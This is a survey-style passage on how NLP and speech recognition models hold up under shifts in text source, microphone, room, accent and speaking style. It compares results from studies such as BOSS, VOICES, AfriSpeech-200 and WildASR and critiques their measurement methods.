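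One task in BOSS is to decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. T5-Large, trained on Amazon reviews, scored 90.9 on other Amazon reviews, 75.2 on film reviews from SST, 49.9 on tweets and 47.4 on DynaSent, which includes sentences people wrote to fool models. The last three are the shifted sets in BOSS, and the model averaged 57.5 on them, compared with 75.0 on all six candidate sets.

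That difference comes from the selection rule. BOSS is useful for developers who want a test that models won't saturate quickly, but its performance drops can't show how much an ordinary change of source lowers performance. Its datasets also differ in annotators and procedures, so the effects of these differences are mixed with the effect of the source, a problem that Miller and colleagues worked hard to remove.

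Yuan and colleagues found an exception to the linear relationship seen in the SQuAD study. On most pairs of datasets, models with better scores on the original test again had proportionally better scores on the shifted one. But when models trained on MNLI were tested on ANLI, a separate dataset for the same task that people wrote to fool models, ANLI scores first fell as MNLI scores improved and rose only later. A line fitted to weak models could therefore give the wrong direction of the trend for strong ones.

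### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The comparison by Awadalla and colleagues ended with models from 2022, before chat models became common. The evidence about later models is indirect. The best models of 2024 did as well on the new problems in GSM1k as on the old ones, but both sets contain the same kind of text. *Humanity's First Exam* covers models from 2026, but it uses specially written variants, not text from new sources.

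*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions of well-known tests lowers models' scores significantly but leaves their ranking fairly stable. Miller and colleagues also found lower scores and a stable ranking when they changed the source of the text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) evaluates 19 open models on 12 tests whose questions have dates, and finds that recent results predict performance on the next questions better than older results do. The age of a text evidently still matters, at least for open models, but neither this paper nor the 2025 one compares sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

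The best models probably no longer lose 17 points on product reviews, since XLNet-123 had already reduced the loss to 9 by 2020, but how much of the gap remains is uncertain. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argued that some popular tests on shifted data had become outdated and that further work with them would teach researchers little, even though models still had major weaknesses on contrast sets.

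The four SQuAD sets have been publicly available with their answers since 2020, so a 2026 model may have trained on all of them, and its results on them would not be conclusive. A convincing test would need Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and reviews written after the model's training ended, with new questions and a new human score for each source.

### Finding the feature that causes a failure

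Even a perfect repetition of the recipe shows only that something about the new text makes models fail. A product review differs from an encyclopedia article in vocabulary, spelling, punctuation, subject and order of ideas, all at once. The questions differ too, because people ask different things about products than about encyclopedia topics. The answers in the Amazon set, for example, include more adjective phrases.

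Miller and colleagues tried to explain the losses by reweighting the old results. For example, if a model scores 100 on one type of answer and 75 on another, it scores 87.5 overall on an old test with equal numbers of both. If 70% of the answers in the new test are of the harder type, its expected score is 82.5, so the new mixture explains a loss of 5 points. On the Reddit test set, the mixture of answer types explained only 2 to 3 of the 14 points lost, and differences in sentence structure between question and answer explained 1.9 points.

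Reweighting by the kind of reasoning a question required explained almost none of the loss, even though the test sets differed in this respect. In samples of 192 questions, the share that required general knowledge to connect the question's words with the passage's was 8.3% on SQuAD, 20.3% on Reddit and 18.8% on Amazon. The number of words or sentences in a passage did not explain the loss either.

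This method can find only features that the old test already contains. Wikipedia has hardly any sarcasm or rambling anecdotes, so reweighting its questions cannot predict how a model will handle them. Questions in the same category may also be harder on the new text, for instance if place names are misspelled or abbreviated more often on Reddit.

To identify the cause, researchers would have to go back to matched examples. An editor could correct only the spelling and punctuation of the Reddit posts, much as Bawden did for RoCS-MT, and the models could answer the same questions about both versions. Spelling and punctuation would be the main problem if the corrections recovered most of the lost points. If they recovered only one or two, researchers could next try replacing the slang or putting the events of the story in order.

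## The same words recorded again: other microphones, rooms and speakers

Researchers can create matched examples of speech without an editor. They can record a sentence with several microphones at once, play an old recording in a new room, or ask many people to read the same text. Each method changes more than the one before it, which makes it harder to tell why a recogniser failed.

### One utterance, several microphones

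The AMI corpus contains 100 hours of meetings. Participants wore headset microphones while others, farther away, recorded the same conversation on the same timeline, according to Yi, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Distilling Knowledge Using Parallel Data for Far-field Speech Recognition*. The WERs of two recognisers on these recordings show how the choice of measure can decide which one looks more robust. One is the second large version of Whisper, and the other is wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model trained on LibriSpeech:

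| Model | Headsets | One distant microphone | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 16.9% | 36.4% | 19.5 | 115% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 37.0% | 67.6% | 30.6 | 83% |

Whisper's WER rose by fewer points than wav2vec's but by a larger factor, more than doubling. Relative measures usually penalise the more accurate model in this way. To grow by the same factor, wav2vec's WER would have had to reach 80%. Whisper also did better on the logit scale. If we treat WER as roughly the share of words a model gets wrong, the odds of an error rose by a factor of 2.8 for Whisper and 3.6 for wav2vec. Whisper is clearly the better choice in practice, since it made slightly fewer errors on the distant microphone than wav2vec made on the headsets.

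Training on distant recordings doesn't remove the loss of accuracy, so unfamiliarity with distant sound can't be the whole explanation. Yi and colleagues' network trained on headset recordings had a WER of 28.2% on other headset recordings. A network of the same size trained on distant recordings had a WER of 55.4% on distant ones. Training it to imitate a stronger network trained on headset recordings lowered this only to 50.7%.

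Distant microphones also pick up everybody in the room. *DiPCo*, the Dinner Party Corpus (Van Segbroeck, Zaid and colleagues, 2019), contains ten dinner conversations, each among four Amazon employees. Each person wore a headset, and five devices around the room held another 35 microphones. Transcribers listened to each headset and wrote down only its wearer's words. If a neighbour talks at the same time, a distant recording contains both voices, and a recogniser that correctly writes down the neighbour's words is penalised for adding extra words. The correct output is therefore arguably different for the two microphones, even though they recorded the same moment. The best baseline system had a WER of 42.1% on the headsets and 77.5% on the distant microphones, and some of that difference must come from overlapping talk.

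The German Tuda-De corpus avoids this problem, because one volunteer at a time reads a sentence to several microphones. Milde and Köhn (2018), in *Open Source Automatic Speech Recognition for German*, measured the WER of one recogniser on each of them:

| Microphone | WER |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Kinect, raw signal | 15.0% |
| Samson studio microphone | 15.2% |
| Yamaha table microphone | 15.8% |
| Microsoft Kinect, after its own processing | 20.9% |
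| Built-in laptop microphone beside a noisy fan | 63.4% |

Microphone quality made almost no difference, since a simple table microphone did nearly as well as a studio one. Software mattered more. The Kinect's built-in processing, which is supposed to focus on the speaker, made voices sound tinny and results almost six points worse than those from the same device without it.

The laptop recordings are very hard even for people to understand, and the official test leaves them out. Omitting them makes sense in a test of robustness, for the same reason that the video reviewers removed frames in which the object had blurred.

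### One recording, played again in a room

In *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) re-recorded existing speech by playing 3,903 LibriSpeech recordings by 300 readers through a loudspeaker in two furnished rooms. Twelve microphones stood on tables, hung from the ceiling or sat behind obstacles. In each room, the researchers played every recording four times, once without added noise and once each with a television, music and a babble of nine voices in the background. Each original recording therefore has 96 new versions (12 microphones × 2 rooms × 4 backgrounds), and the original transcript applies to all of them.

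A recogniser from SRI International, one of the organisations behind the corpus, had a WER of 9.3% on the original recordings. In the smaller room, the effects of the room and distance alone doubled this to 19.0%, and adding babble raised it to 33.0%.

Replay keeps the reader's pace, pitch and slips, so none of these can explain a change in WER. But it also removes the ways people adapt their speech to a room. Someone talking over a television raises their voice, which changes its pitch as well as its loudness. Richey and colleagues kept the loudspeaker at about 65 decibels, with the noise at about 50. The replayed speech may therefore be harder to recognise than real speech in the same noise, although it could be easier for a recogniser that performs poorly on raised voices. The team also put the loudspeaker on a motorised platform to imitate a speaker's moving head. The platform turned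 ten degrees every hour, so it rarely moved during a sentence.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* has results for eleven systems from autumn 2026 on 100 of these sentences, each by a different reader. The replayed versions all come from one distant microphone in one room. These are six of the systems:

| System | Original | Distant microphone | Distant, with television | Distant, with babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
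| Whisper (large, version 3) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 2.2% | 5.0% | 12.4% | 52.5% |
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.5% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

Distance alone no longer causes many errors, but background voices still do. The ranking of the systems also depends on the background, so it can't be predicted from quiet recordings alone. Zoom was worse than average with the distant microphone in a quiet room, but it had the lowest WER of all eleven systems both with the television and with babble in the background. The television raised Zoom's WER by 2.6 points and Deepgram's by 40.

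Most of the systems' errors with babble were missing words, and some systems returned almost no text. They did not transcribe the background voices. Gemini's main problem was returning no text within 30 seconds, which happened on 67 of the 100 clips. On the other 33, its WER was 40.3%.

The WERs with babble are far above SRI's 33.0% from 2018, but that doesn't mean recognisers have got worse, because the SRI test used a different room and included microphones close to the loudspeaker. There is also no score for human listeners on the new clips, so it is unclear how many of the words a person could have caught. Some systems may have been trained on the original LibriSpeech recordings, which would exaggerate their loss of accuracy on the new clips.

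### One text, many voices

In EARS, another collection used in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Whispering raised Gemini's WER from 0.9% to 1.1%, but Zoom's from 0.9% to 25.0%.

A model's average error rate can be much lower than its error rate for a particular speaker. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.6 Pro had a WER of 8.1% on the whispered recordings overall, but 20% or more for 17 of the 107 speakers. Errors can also come from software other than the recognition model. The WER of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR rose from 1.1% to 32.0%, probably because of a separate program that detects which parts of a recording contain speech. On another set of whispered messages, relaxing that program's settings reduced the proportion of missing words from 32% to 6%.

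Researchers usually study accents with collections of many speakers. The Speech Accent Archive has about 3,000 recordings of one short paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella". L2-ARCTIC has only 24 speakers, four for each of six first languages, but each reads for about an hour. In ALLSSTAR, 102 non-native and 26 native speakers of English each read 120 sentences. Voice, speed and sometimes equipment change along with the accent in all three collections, so a difference between two speakers can have many causes. To learn much about an accent, researchers have to average over many speakers.

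A single paragraph also contains few words, and some models may have seen it often in training. *VIBE* (2026) tested how much the answers of audio language models depend on the speaker's accent. It offers some reassurance, because it ranked the models similarly on the Speech Accent Archive and on L2-ARCTIC (a correlation of 0.76).

Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021), in *SD-QA*, studied how such differences affect people who ask a device a question. They had 255 people read questions aloud in 24 dialects of five languages. Google's recogniser transcribed the recordings, and a BERT model then searched for the passage with the answer.

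With Google's US English recogniser, the WER was 9.0% for speakers from the southeastern United States and 14.0% for speakers from northern India. Using Google's country-specific versions instead lowered the WER for Kenyans from 13.7% to 11.0% but raised it for the northern Indian speakers to 17.3%.

The effect on the answers was smaller. With the original written questions, the BERT model chose passages with an F1 score of 53.4. With the US recogniser's transcripts, it averaged 51.0 over the eleven English dialects, and the best and worst dialects were 4.5 points apart. The country versions raised the average to 51.7 but widened the gap to 5.4 points. In Kiswahili, the WER was about ten points higher for Tanzanians than for Kenyans, but their F1 scores differed by only 1.2 points. Both groups scored about 12 points lower than with the written questions. Many transcription errors evidently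 fall on words that don't affect the answer, so a difference in WER between groups doesn't show how much less useful the system is to one of them.

Faisal and colleagues point out that where people live is an imperfect guide to their accent, and that reading a question aloud differs from asking one. *VoiceBench* (2024) reports a similar pattern on the same recordings for voice assistants that process speech directly. Several did about equally well on Australian and US English but notably worse on Indian and Philippine English.

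The text can also be a single word. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained small networks on Google Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of 35 words. To test the networks on new speakers, they took other recordings of some of these words: the digits, "yes" and "no" from Common Voice, which volunteers record, and the digits from an old Texas Instruments corpus.

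Networks trained with engine noise and gunshots in the background became much better at recognising commands in noise, but not commands from new speakers. The best network's error rate on one noisy test fell from 13.2% to 4.8%, while the best error rate on Common Voice, which tested new speakers, rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. Feeding the networks the output of HuBERT, a large model already trained on unlabelled speech, lowered the Common Voice figure to 2.0%. Robustness to noise is separate from robustness to new voices, and improving one can worsen the other.

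The study also shows that ratios can be misleading measures of robustness. Baranger and Maison divided each network's old gap between the two tests by its new gap, subtracted 1 and averaged the results over 40 networks. Training with engine noise scored 30.4 on Common Voice by this measure, although accuracy had fallen. This is probably because one or two networks happened to score almost the same on both tests, which made the new gap tiny and the ratio very large.

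### Accent gaps from 2021 to 2025

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether recognisers are getting better at accented speech. They tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual. Their eight datasets come from four corpora: the Speech Accent Archive, two parts of L2-ARCTIC, four parts of ALLSSTAR, and OpenSLR83, which has accents from Britain and Ireland. None of the developers had used these corpora to evaluate their systems.

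For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues averaged each accent's WER over all 16 systems. They then measured the gap between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, which was southern British English in OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English in the other datasets. The gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers in OpenSLR83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in ALLSSTAR.

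The gap narrowed significantly over time on only two datasets. On the read sentences of L2-ARCTIC, the correlation between release date and gap was −0.60, but even the system that did best on the Vietnamese accent had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83, the correlation was −0.75, but the gap grew again with the latest releases and was back at the 9-point average by the last one.

Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks. They took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse and averaged the increase in WER:

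| Dataset | Worst accent | Average setback, worst accent | Average setback, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
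| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference between accents was significant on every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. In the most extreme case, when speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, read the second list of hearing-test sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than the Whisper version released before it. Smaller increases in WER can still ruin a sentence. When a Nkore speaker read "draw me a sheep", the second large version of Whisper transcribed it correctly, but Nvidia's newer Canary produced "turn me a say".

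Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered accents in English, while US English was always included. A developer would therefore notice if a new system did worse on US English, but might miss a decline on other accents. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether developers who check more accents have fewer setbacks.

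Choosing the worst accent in each dataset makes sense for finding out how badly a recogniser can serve a group of people, but it makes the gaps larger than they are for most accents. The more accents a dataset has, the worse the results for its worst accent are likely to be. ALLSSTAR has 22 accents in most parts and OpenSLR83 has six, so their gaps aren't directly comparable.

Chance also affects which accent comes out worst, because there are so few speakers. L2-ARCTIC has four Vietnamese speakers and ALLSSTAR averages about five per first language, so one person who mumbles or has a poor recording can make the whole accent look difficult. Metzger and colleagues also report failures in an accent that those same failures helped to select. MMS's 65-point jump alone adds about 4 points to the average WER for Nkore speakers. It would be safer to choose the worst accent using half of the speakers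 and measure its gap on the other half.

Some of the comparisons are weak for other reasons. The spontaneous part of L2-ARCTIC has 22 recordings but no standard-accent speaker, so one of the researchers recorded the only example of standard English, and the gap there depends on that one voice. The Irish recordings are all of men. The four parts of ALLSSTAR draw on the same group of speakers, as do the two parts of L2-ARCTIC, so the eight datasets are not eight independent tests.

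With only 16 systems, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.5 in either direction to be significant, so some of the other six gaps may have narrowed undetected. The order of release also mixes systems with different aims. MMS was meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and its poor results did not make recognition worse for people who kept using Whisper. Finding out whether speakers with these accents are better served than before would require tracking the best system available at each date.

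The study is therefore good evidence that large gaps remained in 2025 and that a newer recogniser can be far worse for some speakers, but weaker evidence that progress on accents has stalled.

### Worst-of-k scores for speech

Nobody appears to have published a worst-of-k score for matched recordings like these. Speech engineers tend to compute a best-of-k score instead, to find out how much they could gain by picking the right microphone for each sentence. *Learning to Rank Microphones for Distant Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Brutti and colleagues, 2021) does this for the dinner-party recordings of CHiME-6, a speech recognition competition. A randomly chosen microphone gave a WER of 68.0%, and the best one for each utterance gave 51.3%. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) reports 7.2% for the best of five microphones and 10.7% for a combination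 of their signals. The best-microphone figures are optimistic, since finding the best microphone requires the correct transcript.

We can't infer much about the worst case from a best-of-k score. *The DIRHA-English corpus and related tasks for distant-speech recognition in domestic environments* (2017) reports an error rate, counted in speech sounds, of 55.4% for a random choice among six living-room microphones and 44.0% for the best choice. The other five microphones must therefore have averaged about 57.7%. The worst-of-6 rate is at least that high, but could be much higher.

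Averages for each microphone are no more informative, because the worst-of-k score also depends on whether the errors occur in the same sentences. For the three Tuda-De microphones with WERs of 15.0%, 15.2% and 15.8%, the worst-of-3 WER could be anywhere from about 16% to 46%.

Several existing collections could settle this. Richey and colleagues replayed LibriSpeech and recorded it with twelve microphones for every combination of room and background. In *Libri-adhoc40*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2021) replayed LibriSpeech to 40 synchronised microphones in an office. For differences between speakers, SD-QA has each English question in eleven dialects. *Multi-Axis Speech Similarity via Factor-Partitioned Embeddings* (2026) lists others, including VCTK, in which 109 people with various accents read many of the same sentences, and rehasp, in which one person reads the same sentences several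 times.

The variants need to be of similar difficulty, however. *Beyond Word Error Rate* comes with all its transcripts, so anyone could compute a worst-of-4 WER for the 100 replayed sentences. But the version with babble would nearly always be the worst, so the result would hardly differ from the WER with babble alone. A more useful test would compare the twelve microphones in one quiet room, after listeners had removed any recordings that people can't understand.

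How a collection was filtered also matters. ParallelVox, described in *Bayesian Speech Synthesizers Can Learn from Multiple Teachers* (2025), has 3,306 texts that the same person recorded at least twice, which would suit a test of robustness if the recordings had not been filtered. Its makers wanted clean examples for speech synthesis, so they ran Whisper on every recording and dropped those with too high a WER. That removed many of the failures that a robustness test would need to count.

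## Test sets from new speakers, settings and speaking styles

Most speech exists in only one recording, because a phone call or a family dinner can't be repeated word for word with a different speaker. To test recognisers on such speech, researchers compare average error rates on collections that differ in speakers, settings and speaking styles, even though the words also differ.

### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

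In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of effective robustness from image classification to speech recognition. They trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet, then tested it on standard collections that they had not used for training. Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. On 13 other test sets, Whisper's average WER was 12.8% and wav2vec's was 29.3%, and the relative reduction in WER averaged 55.2% per set. The smallest Whisper model had a WER of 6.7% on LibriSpeech but did about as well on the other sets as the best model trained on LibriSpeech.

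Radford and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between people and machines measured two different abilities. Someone who transcribes LibriSpeech for a test has usually had little or no practice on it, so the human score measures how well people cope with unfamiliar recordings. A model trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech is tested on recordings similar to its training data. In 2015, the recogniser Deep Speech 2 had a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, slightly better than the human 5.8%, and its developers suspected that there was little room for improvement. Later systems reduced the WER to 1.4%, but models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other collections.

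Whisper came close to human accuracy on these unfamiliar collections, though the human score came from one person. Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. The service with computer-assisted transcribers beat Whisper by 1.15 points, and the other four beat it by a fraction of a point. But some of these recordings may have been in Whisper's training data, which came from the internet. They were taken from a set of videos and podcasts that bloggers had used to compare recognisers, and the only test transcripts that Radford and colleagues report removing from the training data are those of TED talks.

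OpenAI did not publish the training data. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, therefore repeated the project with data that other researchers can inspect. They collected three million hours of English recordings with transcripts, filtered them down to one million and trained models with Whisper's design. The second version of their largest model, trained on 680,000 hours, happens to have the same WER on clean LibriSpeech as the other two models:

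| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper (large, version 2) | OLMoASR (large, version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean recordings | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder recordings | 6.2% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| WSJ (newspaper text read aloud) | 7.7% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 10.5% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament) | 17.9% | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 28.3% | 13.8% | 11.7% |
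| Common Voice (volunteers reading) | 29.9% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| CORAAL (interviews with African Americans) | 35.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 29.4% |
| Average of all 13 sets except clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% | 13.4% |

The average includes five sets that the table omits, among them the two AMI microphones from the previous section.

Whisper's advantage over wav2vec shrinks to only 16% fewer errors on the harder LibriSpeech recordings. This is further evidence that some of Whisper's effective robustness comes from the choice of reference test, LibriSpeech, which wav2vec had trained on.

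Ngo and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, training two identical small models for the same total number of hours, one on web recordings and the other on a mixture of academic speech collections. The web-trained model usually did better on short clips, although its lead shrank to 0.2 points in the longest training run. The academic mixture had an unfair advantage because it included training recordings from several of the test collections. The web-trained model made fewer errors on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which the academic mixture did not include. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the difference in their results must come from the data.

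Web data helps only in large quantities and after cleaning. A medium-sized Whisper model trained on 3,405 hours averaged 30.5% WER on 12 English test sets. The average fell to 10.9% with 54,486 hours and to 9.9% with all 681,070. Many transcripts on the internet are the output of older recognisers, and repeated lines are one sign of this. When Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts with repeated lines, the average WER of their smallest model fell from 37.2% to 22.7%.

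### Black and white speakers in the United States

An average over many collections doesn't show whether a recogniser works equally well for different groups of speakers. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The Black speakers came from CORAAL and the white speakers from the Voices of California project, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*. The researchers matched snippets from the two projects by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets per group, averaging 17 seconds.

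The five systems' average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong, making the transcript too poor to use, in more than 20% of the Black speakers' samples but in fewer than 2% of the white speakers'.

The matched recordings still differ in some respects, because two projects made them in different places and probably with different equipment. Koenecke and colleagues found an equally large gap when they compared identical phrases that speakers in both groups had happened to say, so vocabulary and grammar can't be the main cause. Equipment still could be, but the disparity was greater for speakers who used more African American Vernacular English, and a difference between the two projects can't easily explain a difference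 among speakers recorded by one of them.

Whisper's results on CORAAL suggest that later progress has been mixed. Version 3 of the large model has a slightly lower average WER than version 2 on the 14 short-clip sets that Ngo and colleagues used (11.7% against 12.1%), but a higher WER on CORAAL (18.7% against 16.2%). This resembles the setbacks that Metzger and colleagues found for other accents. On full-length CORAAL interviews, however, version 3 did marginally better (19.4% against 19.6%), so the setback may have more to do with short clips than with the speakers. Neither comparison measures the current racial gap, because neither includes matched white speakers.

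### 120 African accents

Anyone making a test for a particular group has to find speakers and decide what they should say. In *AfriSpeech-200*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) wanted to test speech recognition for African doctors who dictate their notes in English. They built a website where 2,463 people read sentences aloud, and published 200 hours of the recordings. The speakers came from 13 countries and reported 120 accents, and about two thirds of the clips came from Nigeria.

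The sentences came from Wikipedia, medical texts and African news sites. Few of them contained African names, which recognisers often get wrong, so the team also filled in 140 template sentences with African names and cities, tropical diseases and medicines. About 30% of the collection comes from these templates. Reviewers checked 10 to 30 clips from each new speaker and later a random 10% of each paid speaker's work. They excluded any paid speaker who had more than 30% of their checked clips rejected.

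Whisper's largest model had a WER of 24.0% on the general sentences and 37.5% on the clinical ones. A wav2vec model trained only on LibriSpeech had WERs of 64.1% and 79.7%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Radford and colleagues. Olatunji and colleagues measured a WER of 16.7% for Whisper even on clean LibriSpeech, probably because they did less to standardise spelling and formatting before counting errors.

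Besides handling accents, a recogniser in this test has to allow for the fact that "full stop" may be a command, because the speakers read punctuation marks aloud, as doctors do when dictating. Some speakers also expanded abbreviations. If the prompt was "Breast CA" and the speaker said "breast cancer", a recogniser was penalised for transcribing the speech exactly.

Olatunji and colleagues then trained the medium-sized Whisper model on their collection. Its WER on the general sentences fell from 27.6% to 19.2%, and its errors on 20 accents that were not in the training data fell by 44% on average. But its WER on LibriSpeech rose from 16.6% to 41.8%. The model may have become worse at recognising audiobooks, or it may have learned to write transcripts in AfriSpeech's format, which LibriSpeech's scoring penalises. If it learned the format, that also explains some of the gain on new accents.

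The figures for single accents are uncertain too, since the test set has only about seven speakers per accent. Speakers described their accents in their own words, so "Zulu" and "isiZulu", two names for the same language, became separate groups. Microsoft's recogniser had a WER of 32.9% for Zulu and 25.4% for isiZulu. If two samples of one accent can differ by more than seven points, a gap of that size between two accents may well be chance.

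### Slips of the tongue

People make a slip of the tongue once or twice a minute in free conversation, but rarely when reading prompts aloud. In *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025) ran podcasts containing 5,300 slips through WhisperX, a program that adapts Whisper to long recordings. The slips came from a research database that records both what each speaker said and what they meant to say.

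In a sound error, the speaker mispronounces the intended word. In a word error, the speaker says a different word, such as "username" for "password". WhisperX handled them quite differently:

| Type of slip | Wrote the intended word | Wrote what the speaker said | Wrote something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound error | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Word error | 43% | 31% | 26% |

Alderete and colleagues count a transcription as accurate if it gives either the intended or the spoken word, which yields an accuracy of 83% for sound errors and 74% for word errors. Someone writing subtitles might accept either word, but a court reporter needs "username" if the witness said "username", even if the witness clearly meant another word. A sound error fits the definition of a natural perturbation fairly well, because the intended word is usually the right output. For a word error, the right output depends on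 who will use the transcript.

When speakers said the wrong word, WhisperX wrote the intended one 43 percentage points more often if they broke off partway through than if they finished. Alderete and colleagues suggest that a fragment such as "mov-" gives a recogniser less evidence for the wrong word, so it relies more on the rest of the sentence. Speakers' own corrections made the intended word only about 11 points more likely after a word error, but they also made a wrong transcription about 13 points more likely.

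The podcasts have no complete human transcripts, so nobody knows how often WhisperX gets ordinary words in the same episodes wrong. Without that comparison, the study can't show how much harm the slips do. The program that sorted the results was right only about 85% of the time, and it put everything it could not match in the "something else" column, so the figures in that column may be too high.

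### WildASR

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) put many kinds of difficult speech into one test, WildASR, and ran seven recognisers on it. They work at Boson AI, which develops voice models. The test covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and uses only human voices.

Some of its difficulties are artificial, however. For the environmental part, Tay and colleagues added effects such as simulated echo and telephone sound to existing recordings. They also made the cut-off clips by trimming recordings mid-sentence or mid-word. The other parts contain unaltered speech and cover children, older adults, accents, very short utterances and speech that mixes English with another language.

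These are the error rates for different groups of speakers. The English figures are WERs, and the Chinese ones count wrong characters instead of words:

| System | Accents, English | Accents, Chinese | Children, English | Children, Chinese | Older adults, English | Older adults, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (large, version 3) | 4.1% | 51.0% | 21.7% | 52.0% | 0.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6% | 40.7% | 29.4% | 39.9% | 1.1% | 36.0% |
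| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 49.9% | 25.1% | 58.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 62.5% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 0.7% | 41.4% |
| Scribe V1 | 2.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% | 65.1% | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| Deepgram Nova 2 | 6.6% | 59.2% | 27.4% | 54.4% | 2.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8% | 7.5% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 1.5% | 18.6% |

Children's speech is clearly hard for every system in both languages. Tay and colleagues also conclude that recognisers are more robust in English than in Chinese, but the table is weak evidence for this because the recordings differ so much between the two languages. The older English speakers include anyone aged 50 or over, while the Chinese ones come from conversations with very old people. Whisper's WER on the older English speakers is 0.2%, a tenth of its WER on clean LibriSpeech, so those recordings are a poor test of how well recognisers handle ageing voices. The English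 accents include Canadian and Australian, which most recognisers handle well. The Chinese accents are regional varieties of Mandarin, some of which may be much further from the standard language.

Some of the Chinese figures also depend on the wording of the prompt. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded instructions to transcribe the same clips. The standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.6 points in English but 46.1 points for Chinese children, so the 58.6% in the table could have been very different with another prompt.

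Short utterances, such as "stop" or "yeah", had the highest WERs in English, from 38.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 73.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the cut-off English clips, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest WER (10.6%) and GPT-4o Transcribe the highest (38.1%), so neither system is more robust overall. The systems differed even more on mixed speech, such as Korean mixed with English, where Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 9.4% and Qwen2-Audio 211.7%. A rate that high is possible only if Qwen2-Audio added a great deal of text.

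Some of the added text was fluent but invented. Given a clip that ended after "so Putin took the", one system completed the sentence and added a claim about the West. Given a clip of "Yeah", another output an apology for being unable to listen to audio. Such inventions could be dangerous if a voice assistant acts on them, for instance if it extends "delete" to "delete all".

Tay and colleagues measured this with a hallucination error rate, the share of transcripts with invented content. In English, the rate was 20.5% to 38.5% for short utterances and 6.1% to 12.4% for cut-off clips. It can differ widely from the ordinary error rate, which counts errors in words or characters. On short Japanese utterances, Whisper had a character error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination rate of only 9.4%. A few transcripts with long stretches of extra text would explain both figures.

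People who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech is intelligible. Tay and colleagues do not break this figure down by type of speech. Separate figures for three-year-olds' speech and for one-second clips would be useful, since people may also struggle with these without context.

### Public rankings and hidden test sets

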